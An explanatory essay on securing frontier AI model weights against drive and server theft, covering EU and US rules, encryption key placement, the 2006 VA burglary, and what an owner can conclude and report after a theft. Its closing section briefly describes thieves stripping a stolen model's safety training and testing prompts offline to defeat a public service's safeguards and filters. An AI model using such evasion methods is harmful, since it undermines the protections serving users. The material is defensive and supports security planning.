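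These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they also cover an old backup tape in a vault. The Code exempts a model once a more capable one is available for anyone to download. The developer also has to say which kinds of attacker its measures should stop and report its measures to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator starts from the developer's own account of how it protects the drives.

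California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of measures to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum key length or specifies where keys must be stored, so a developer that promised only "industry-standard encryption" could keep that promise with a key file on every server.

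Covering unreleased models is important because developers often use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Researchers may make many experimental copies during this time, and a rule that applied only from release would miss them.

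### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU Code in 2025. They also publish their own frameworks and revise them often, so anyone relying on a promise should check that it is still in the current version.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls in place for its model Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND's levels SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. OpenAI's framework of the same year called for layered controls on its more dangerous models, and gave regular outside audits as one example.

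These promises mostly cover networks and staff access. They don't explain how a server unlocks its drives after a restart, which outsiders need to know to judge the risk from a stolen server. The companies may have good reasons for keeping this private, since under RAND's SL4 developers should treat details of the system protecting the weights as sensitive. But outsiders then have to rely on the developer's word or on an auditor who has seen the servers.

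An audit is useful here only if it covers the machines that store the weights. AI companies commonly have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both are general assessments of how an organisation manages security, and either may cover only the systems that handle customers' data. A reader should check whether it also covers training storage, backups and inference servers, and whether the auditor tried to read a drive or only read the policy on encrypting drives.

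### Rules for other valuable data

RAND's SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171. The media section of SP 800-171 requires owners to control and track drives that leave the premises, protect backups, and ban portable drives that have no identifiable owner. The 2020 edition, which RAND cites, requires encryption on drives in transit unless "alternative physical safeguards" protect them. A locked case and an escort might therefore be enough, but the Californian trucks that disappeared in 2026 reportedly had escorts. The 2024 edition requires encryption for stored data without this exception, so an owner who claims to follow SP 800-171 should say which edition.

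The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends broader NIST rules for unreleased weights. A developer can use the Cybersecurity Framework or a close equivalent, or the SP 800-53 controls meant for systems where a breach would do the most harm. The profile's references include SC-28, the SP 800-53 control for stored data.

FIPS 140-3 is a standard for testing encryption products, such as an HSM or the encrypting part of a drive. Level 1 requires no special physical protection. At Level 2, tampering has to leave visible signs, and at Level 3 the product also has to react when someone opens it, for instance by erasing its keys. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use extreme temperatures or voltages. A certificate covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware, but not how the owner uses them. NIST scheduled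 the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to its historical list in September 2026.

A certificate may not cover every part of a product that protects the data. In a case from early 2010, researchers at the German security company SySS examined memory sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that used AES-256 and had FIPS 140-2 certificates. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the stick a code to unlock it. The code was always the same, so the researchers wrote a program that sent it directly and opened the sticks without the password. In its first analysis, NIST attributed the fault to the password software, which its certification did not cover.

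PCI DSS addresses a weakness that most of the AI rules do not. Since March 2025 it has not accepted disk encryption alone as protection for stored card numbers, except on removable media, because a running computer decrypts the disk for anyone who gains access to it. Applying this rule to weights would mean encrypting the files as well as the drives. Under PCI DSS, the owner should also wrap the data key with a separately stored key of at least equal strength, keep it in an HSM or similar device, or split it into parts.

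The NSA's scheme, called Commercial Solutions for Classified, goes furthest in preparing for a stolen device. It requires two layers of encryption from independent products on the agency's approved list, each with its own password or other credential. Suppose that 5% of drive models have a flaw that lets a thief in, and 5% of software encryption products do too. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is

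0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one in 400. But if the server reads both keys from the same file on its system disk, a thief who finds the file gets through both layers.

### An encrypted server that stores its own key

Suppose a developer stores a model's weights on an inference server. The developer encrypts the volume with AES-256 and keeps the key in a file on the unencrypted system disk so that the server can restart unattended. An inspector asks whether the stored weights are encrypted with a key of at least 128 bits. The encryption software reports that they are, and the inspector marks the requirement as met.

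Like the Flock camera, this server doesn't protect its stored data from a thief who takes the whole machine. Moving the key lets the server meet more rules, but doesn't necessarily stop that thief from reading the data.

| Where the key is | Storage rules it could meet | What a thief with the whole server gets |
|---|---|---|
| In a file on the system disk | SL1, and the Californian law if the developer promised no more | The key and the weights |
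| On the server's TPM, without a PIN | Also the EU Code's wording on keys | A machine that unlocks its own drives |
| In a key management system, with the login details on the system disk | SL2, if the system accepts those details as authentication | The weights, if the server can still reach the system and nobody has blocked it |
| In a key management system that also requires the server's TPM and the right network | SL2 and, on most readings, the EU Code | Nothing usable away from the site |

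The TPM without a PIN is the arrangement most likely to mislead a careful inspector. The EU Code specifies a TPM, but if a thief took the whole server and turned it on elsewhere, it would still unlock its drives.

### Naming the measures or the result

A rule can require a specific measure, such as 256-bit encryption, or it can require a result, such as keeping out a criminal gang, and leave the method to the developer.

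Standards that name specific measures are easier to follow and check. They give a small developer without specialists a list, and they make it harder for a large developer to argue that its own arrangement is good enough. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could write effective security requirements with help from the national security community, which knows more about state attackers than many companies do. RAND's interviews support naming measures at the lower levels, because the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

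The argument for specifying results rather than measures is that a measure can be badly chosen or go out of date. A developer might meet the requirement for a TPM with an arrangement that fails, while another has a safer design that the rule doesn't mention. The European Commission's text allows for this by recognising developers who can show equal or better security by other means. The weakness of specifying results is that they are hard to observe. Nobody can directly measure whether a system would "likely thwart" a crime syndicate, and a year without a known theft may only mean that a theft went undetected.

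Rules can also combine security goals with specific measures. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template in the voice of an imaginary developer. Another version of METR's template requires security that meets at least the goals of RAND's SL3 and names some measures, including encryption of the weights.

A rule based on results suits drive theft well because an outsider can test the result. The rule could require that a tester given any drive, or any complete server that is switched off, be unable to read the weights without access to the owner's staff or network. A server that stores its own key file would fail within minutes, whatever its cipher. But the test would miss a second copy of the key in a safe, a passphrase that takes longer to guess than the test lasts, and old unencrypted data in the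 spare cells of a flash drive. The rule would therefore also have to require random keys, a record of every key copy, and encryption before any weights are stored.

An auditor would also have to test enough servers. Suppose that five of a developer's 500 servers have a key file that someone left behind after a repair. If the auditor picks 20 servers at random, the chance of missing all five is

480/500 × 479/499 × 478/498 × 477/497 × 476/496 ≈ 0.81

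After 200 servers, the chance is still about 8%. It is more practical to have software search all 500 system disks for key files, and to use the physical tests to check whether that search misses any.

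## Deciding after a theft whether the weights are exposed

When a drive that may hold weights is stolen, its owner usually can't examine it and has to rely on records made before the theft, the key server's log and what the staff remember. The safe rule is to treat the weights as exposed unless this evidence shows that the thief can't read them.

### The decision in order

| Step | Evidence that settles it | What to assume if the evidence is missing |
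|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the drive and its last contents | Serial number, list of drives, the storage system's map of its files | It held the most valuable model it could have held |
| 2. Show that it was encrypted | A dated check from before the theft, and the date when weights first arrived | The thief can read it |
| 3. Find out where every key was | Key management records, escrow log, a list of everything else the thief took | The thief has any key kept in the same place |
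| 4. Revoke the keys | The key server's log since someone last saw the drive | A stolen server may have obtained its key |
| 5. Judge the likely thief | What the thief took and left, and what access the theft required | The thief wanted the weights |

In step 1, deleted files count as part of the drive's contents because a thief can often recover them. If the developer had already published the weights for anyone to download, the decision ends here because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies then has no value.

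Step 2 needs a record for the individual drive. A policy that all drives must be encrypted is weak evidence, and so is a high average. Suppose that audits have found 98% of a company's drives encrypted, and a thief takes 40 at random. The chance that all 40 are encrypted is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

so it is slightly more likely than not that the thief has at least one readable drive. A report that someone writes after the theft is also weak evidence, because it relies on memory and the writer may want to avoid blame.

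The search for keys in step 3 has to cover every way of unlocking the drive. Linux's LUKS encryption allows up to 32 keys or passphrases for one volume, any of which can decrypt the data key. An engineer may have added a short emergency passphrase years ago to a drive that normally gets its key from a key server, and the thief can try to guess that passphrase instead. The owner also needs a list of everything else that disappeared in the burglary, such as a laptop, a smart card or a notebook of passwords.

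Revocation comes fourth because it relies on knowing which keys exist, but the operator should block the drive's main key as soon as anyone has the drive's serial number. The operator can then check the log to see whether the key server released that key during the theft. If a server last responded normally at 18:40 on Friday and the operator blocked its key at 7:30 on Monday, somebody has to account for every request in nearly 61 hours. A release that nobody can explain means the weights are exposed.

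In step 5, what was stolen can help identify the thief. Someone who takes one flash drive and leaves eight expensive accelerators next to it probably wanted the data. This judgement affects how urgently the owner should respond, but an unencrypted drive is readable whatever the thief's motive.

### Conditions for calling the data unreadable

An owner can call the data on a stolen drive unreadable if all of these conditions hold:

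1. A sound cipher, such as AES-XTS with a random key, covered every part of the drive where weights had ever been.
2. Encryption began before the first weights arrived, or the owner sanitised the drive in between.
3. The drive was locked when the thief took it, or locked itself when it lost power.
4. Nothing the thief took, already had or could reach afterwards can supply the data key.
5. Any passphrase that unlocks the drive was random and long enough to resist unlimited guessing.
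6. Evidence for the first five conditions exists for this particular drive.

If one condition fails, the thief may still never read the drive, but the owner can no longer rely on that. The owner may also have to revise the verdict later, for example after learning that a missing laptop held a copy of the key or that the drive's firmware has a flaw. If the drive's header contains a data key wrapped with RSA, the drive meets the conditions only until somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to break RSA.

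### The Veterans Affairs burglary

On 3 May 2006 burglars took a laptop and an external hard drive from the Maryland home of a data analyst at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006), the data was on the external drive, although press reports concentrated on the laptop. The analyst had copied records on about 26 million veterans to the drive without encryption or a password.

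He told the VA the same day, but its managers took almost two weeks to complete step 1. He seemed so flustered that an information security officer asked him for a written list instead of interviewing him. The list named the databases but hardly mentioned their size. Nobody asked him about it until 15 May, when the inspector general's staff established the scale of the loss in a single interview. The inspector general, George Opfer, told the Senate that local police did not learn for 13 days that the burglars had taken VA data (*Statement of George J. Opfer*, 2006). By then valuable forensic evidence was most likely gone.

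Even after interviewing the analyst, the VA couldn't be sure what was on the drive. He relied on his memory and on the discs and flash drive the burglars had left behind to work out which files it might have held. He was certain he had copied the largest file to the stolen drive, but couldn't remember whether he had since deleted it. The VA had to assume the file was still there, and even a deleted copy might have been recoverable.

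Meanwhile a senior official, Michael McLendon, had rewritten the first report. He added a claim that a statistical program protected most of the critical data and made it hard to access, without asking the analyst or his own programming expert. The VA Office of Inspector General tested the claim and found that its staff could display and print parts of the data without the program. A developer who says that nobody outside the company can open its private weight format should likewise expect a test to show that outsiders can read parts of the data.

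### What a recovered drive can show

On 28 June, 56 days after the burglary, an unidentified person handed in the laptop and drive in response to a $50,000 reward. The FBI first said that the database "remains intact and has not been accessed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Veterans’ Data Appear Secure, FBI Says, After a Stolen Computer Is Recovered*. In July the inspector general reported that both organisations were "highly confident" that nobody had compromised the files. Six days later the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) went further in *Theft of Data from the Department of Veterans Affairs* (2006), which states that the data "has not been compromised in any way".

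An examination of the drive alone could hardly have proved that nobody had copied the data. Opening files in the normal way often changes their recorded time of last access, so unchanged times suggest that nobody opened them that way, but a careful thief can copy files without changing those times. Jon O. (2006), in *FBI Says Data on VA Laptop Not Accessed*, a discussion among security specialists, described how a thief could remove the drive, connect it to another computer in read-only mode, copy everything and put it back. The only traces might be scratches on the screws or fingerprints, and gloves would prevent the fingerprints.

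Investigators work the same way to avoid altering evidence, and many use a write blocker, which anyone can buy. This device sits between the drive and the computer and passes on only commands that change nothing, as Lyle, Mead and Rider explain in *Disk Drive I/O Commands and Write Blocking*. In a laboratory test described in the US Office of Justice Programs' *Test Results Hardware Write Block Device*, one model allowed every read and blocked every command that would have changed stored data.

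The drive's own usage counts are harder to avoid changing. McLeod explains in *Smart Anti-Forensics* that most hard disks record how many hours they have run and how many times they have powered on. A write blocker doesn't stop this because the drive updates the counts itself, according to CGSecurity's *Forensics*. Turning off the drive's monitoring may not help the thief either. In McLeod's tests, quoted in *Am I missing something*, every disk kept changing its power-on count after he did this.

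These counts help only if somebody knows what they were before the theft, as Braun (2006) pointed out in *FBI Says Data on VA Laptop Not Accessed*. Home computer owners rarely know, but data centres often do because their monitoring software collects the counts to predict failures. If the last reading before the theft was 31 power-ons, and the drive never restarted in its own server after that, an investigator who turns on the recovered drive should see 32. A count of 33 means that someone else turned it on too.

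The running time is less informative because copying 2 TB from a fast flash drive takes only minutes, which may not change a count of whole hours. Many newer flash drives also record the total amount of data read, and an unexplained rise of 2 TB would be strong evidence of copying.

Even an unchanged count doesn't prove that nobody read the drive. A laboratory can read the chips or platters without using the drive's own electronics, and people with the right tools can rewrite the counts. In early 2025, buyers in Germany discovered that dealers had reset the counts on heavily used Seagate disks and sold them as new. A lesser-known log inside the disks still showed the real hours.

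How much a clean examination should reassure the owner depends on how likely the thief was to leave traces. Suppose the chance that the thief copied the drive was 10% before the examination, and that a clumsy thief who copied it would have left traces 80% of the time. If the investigators find none, the chance of copying falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

or 2%. For a thief who would have left no traces, it stays at 10%.

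sawaba (2007), in *"We recovered the laptop!" ... so what?*, objected as a forensic practitioner that there was no middle ground between finding evidence of access and not knowing. That is a fair criticism of conclusions drawn from the drive alone. But the inspector general also relied on the rest of the investigation, and facts about the thieves can justify some confidence. In August police arrested two 19-year-olds, according to CBS News' *Teens Nabbed For Military Laptop Theft*. They had not targeted the house and did not know what was on the drive until the news came out, as police said in Computerwoche's *Maryland police arrest pair in theft of VA laptop*.

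This reassured police, but the VA had announced the loss on 22 May, 37 days before the drive came back. Whoever had it during that time could have learned from television what it was worth. Given who the thieves were, probably nobody misused the data. The same kind of inference would be a poor basis for relying on the secrecy of frontier weights, because a single copy is enough to expose them.

### Other common reassurances

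Thieves often want only the hardware, as the cargo thieves of 2026 did, but the owner knows nothing about whoever buys the drive from them. A public announcement can also change what the thief wants, which is a good reason to block the keys first.

Damage to a stolen drive is also weak evidence that the weights are safe, because the owner can't inspect the drive. It may have been called "failed" only because a server no longer detected it, and a laboratory can often replace the faulty part.

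The longer no leaked copy appears, the more reassuring that is, but only if the thief would have published one. A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to share it, and a government has strong reasons to keep it secret. The criminals who opened stolen LastPass vaults didn't need to publish them either.

These reassurances can help an owner decide what to do first. An owner who has lost two unencrypted drives might reasonably look for the one that disappeared alone from a locked cabinet before the one inside a hijacked truck of new servers. Both drives still belong in the same exposure category until someone finds better evidence.

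### Four cases

In this example, a thief pulls a 15 TB flash drive from an inference server. The list of drives shows that Linux encrypted the whole drive on 4 May, two days before the first weights arrived. The only wrapping key is in an HSM in another building, and a check in September found no extra passphrases. The key server's log shows no request for that drive's key after the theft. All six conditions hold, so the data is unreadable.

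No one has publicly shown that a state can break the encryption itself, so if the thief works for a state, the weak point is condition 4. Someone who knew the drive was encrypted and took it anyway may already have the key or expect to get it. The owner should search the key server and its administrators' computers for an intrusion, and treat the verdict as provisional until the search is complete.

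**A switched-off server with a TPM.** The thief takes the complete server, and its TPM releases the key at start-up without a PIN or key server. A burglar will probably give up at the login screen, but a skilled thief can still get the data key, so Condition 4 fails and the owner should treat the weights as exposed.

A random six-digit PIN changes the conclusion if the thief is a burglar, because the TPM limits the number of guesses. A state's laboratory could get around that limit by extracting the TPM's secret and trying all one million PINs on its own computers within minutes. If the server also needed a key from a key server, and the operator blocked that key before the thief could reach the key server, the situation is the same as in the first case.

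If a thief takes ten of the 100 unencrypted drives in a striped store that keeps three copies of each block on random drives, the thief has about 27% of the blocks. These may reveal much of the model's design but are very unlikely to yield a working model. A file small enough to fit in a single block also has about a 27% chance of being on the stolen drives in full, and it might contain a password.

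Before concluding that the weights are only "partly exposed", the owner has to check two records. One is the layout of data across the drives, since ten drives from the same group in an 8+4 erasure code would contain the whole model. The other is the history of discarded drives. If five more had left the store unwiped while it held the same model, someone with all fifteen would have 39% of it. A state could have collected unwiped drives for years and might fill some of the gaps by training, so the owner should treat the weights as exposed if a state is the likely thief.

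**A failed unencrypted drive.** A 30 TB hard disk holding a full checkpoint disappears from a box of failed disks awaiting destruction. Conditions 1 and 2 are not met. The server had stopped detecting the disk, but the fault may be in its circuit board, and replacing the board could make the data readable again. The verdict is that the weights are exposed, even if the most likely thief is a cleaner who wanted to sell the disk. The verdict would be the same if nobody had recorded what was on it.

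| What the thief has | If the thief is a burglar | If the thief is a state |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted drive, key elsewhere | Unreadable | Unreadable, unless a search finds that someone reached the key |
| Switched-off server, TPM alone | Exposed | Exposed |
| The same server with a random PIN | Unreadable | Exposed |
| Ten of 100 unencrypted striped drives | Partly exposed, with a working model very unlikely | Treat as exposed |
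| Failed unencrypted drive with a whole checkpoint | Exposed | Exposed |

### How privacy law treats encrypted data

Privacy laws have dealt with stolen drives for two decades, and many of them excuse an organisation from telling people about a theft if the thief can't read the data.

Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. It is exempt if it had applied measures, such as encryption, that make the data "unintelligible to any person who is not authorised to access it". The separate duty to inform the regulator applies at a lower level of risk.

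The US rule on health data is more precise. It requires notification only for "unsecured" information, and the Department of Health and Human Services defines which methods make data secure. Encryption qualifies if it leaves a "low probability of assigning meaning without use of a confidential process or key" and nobody has compromised the key. The department's guidance adds that the key should be on a separate device or at a separate location from the data. A server that keeps a key file on its system disk or relies on a TPM alone would fail this test. The health guidance is therefore more useful for assessing a stolen server than the EU Code's requirement of a TPM.

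For unsecured health data, the organisation must presume a breach unless an assessment shows a low probability that anyone compromised the information. The department's commentary gives the example of a stolen laptop that is recovered, and forensic analysis shows that nobody accessed the data. The VA case shows how rarely an analysis can establish that nobody did.

All 50 US states have breach notification laws, and most exempt encrypted data in some form. California requires notice if someone acquires encrypted personal data together with a key that could make it readable. Massachusetts defines encryption as at least 128-bit. Several states also let an organisation skip notice if it investigates and decides that harm is unlikely, so it could argue that the thief only wanted the hardware.

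These laws apply directly to some drives with weights on them, because a training server may also hold users' conversations or personal data from the training set. The owner then has to decide whether the weights, the personal data, or both were exposed.

### Duties to report lost weights

The rules written for AI developers say little about encryption. They differ mainly in whether someone has to be hurt before a theft counts.

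| Rule | When the loss of weights counts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, with the removal of weights as a named example | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access or removal that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

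Under both California's and New York's definitions of a "critical safety incident", a developer that loses a drive full of readable frontier weights has no duty to report the theft itself if nobody has died or been injured. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies to critical safety incidents, and the theft becomes one only after an injury. California's definition is in the text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's is in the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

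New York's first version, passed in 2025, was broader. It counted the theft of weights as a "safety incident" if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. No injury was necessary. The legislature then adopted wording close to California's but kept the shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to believe that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

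The duty is nearly useless after a theft because someone must first be injured, and the developer must then connect the injury to a model running on a stranger's computer. The EU Code's five-day deadline is much more useful because it runs from the breach. It is less clear whether stealing an encrypted drive counts as removing the weights under the Code.

Both state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that publicly calls stolen weights unreadable therefore has a legal reason to keep the evidence for each condition.

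### Whether the test for personal records suits weights

The privacy laws set a standard for when data counts as unreadable, and they let an organization stay silent about a theft if the stolen data meets it. The standard suits weights fairly well, but the permission to stay silent doesn't.

Encryption works the same way whatever the data is, but weights are in some respects easier to protect than personal records. A model loses most of its value in a few years, whereas a date of birth stays sensitive for life. A thief who reads 27% of a file of personal records has harmed the people in that part of the file, but the same share of a model may not run at all.

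Losing a dangerous model does a different kind of harm from losing personal records. When 26 million people's records are stolen, most of those people lose little or nothing, and the law requires the organisation to write to them so that they can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit. The loss of a dangerous model is a single large harm, and no list of victims exists in advance. A regulator that deals with thousands of ordinary breaches can accept that one in a hundred "unreadable" drives turns out to be readable, because the few mistakes are small compared with the total. But there are only a few frontier models, and a mistake about one of them may be irreversible.

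Exempting encrypted personal data from reporting saves an organisation from sending millions of letters and worrying the recipients needlessly. Stolen weights are easier to report, because the developer sends only one message to one office. Governments could therefore reasonably ask developers to report every theft of a drive with frontier weights, encrypted or not, and to attach the evidence for their conclusion about whether the weights are exposed.

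Developers might object that the office would receive too many such reports about lost spare disks, and that a spy could learn from the reports exactly where their security is weak. A rule could limit the number by covering only drives that leave the owner's control. The second objection is more serious, because holding the reports would make the office worth breaking into. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but those exemptions don't stop an intruder. Developers could at least leave the location of the keys out of their reports.

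### If the weights are probably exposed

RAND calls planning for the harm after a theft important but leaves it out of its report. No standard procedure exists for responding to the theft of a frontier model, so a developer has to prepare its own.

The developer should tell the police on the first day that the drive holds valuable data, even if it isn't sure what was on the drive. The VA's silence delayed both the local and federal investigations. If a state may be involved, the developer should also tell the national security authorities. Other companies may need to know too, such as a cloud provider whose building the thief entered or a customer whose fine-tuned model was on the drive.

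Deciding whether to go public is harder. The VA's reward brought the drive back, but the VA's announcement also told the holder what was on it. A developer can offer a reward for a server with a particular serial number without mentioning that it holds a model. This makes sense in the first days if the thief seems to be an ordinary burglar and the weights could do serious harm, but only until others need a warning to protect themselves.

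A developer watching for use of the model can start with places where people share or sell files. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it is better to compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning and rounding usually leave each weight close to its old value, whereas the weights of two separately trained models don't match in this way. A thief can disguise a copy by rearranging the model's internal units, but the developer can often detect that too.

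If the thief offers the model as an online service, the developer can send it prompts and compare the answers with its own model's. Some developers could also train a model in advance to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, although further training may remove this behavior. Neither method detects a model that someone uses privately.

The developer therefore needs to start preparing for misuse before a copy appears. It should assume that the thief will remove the model's safety training, and ask what the model can then do that publicly available models can't. If the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use its own copy to search widely used programs and report the flaws to their maintainers. It has to work quickly, because the thief may be able to run the model almost immediately.

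The theft also puts the developer's public service at risk if it runs on the same weights. A thief can test millions of prompts on the stolen copy without being monitored, find those that defeat the safeguards, and then use them on the public service. If the drive also held the filters that screen the service's answers, the thief can practise getting past those too. The developer should replace the filters, monitor the service more closely, and change every password or access key that was on the drive.

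This work can wind down once anyone can download a model of similar ability, because the stolen copy then gives its holder little that others can't get.
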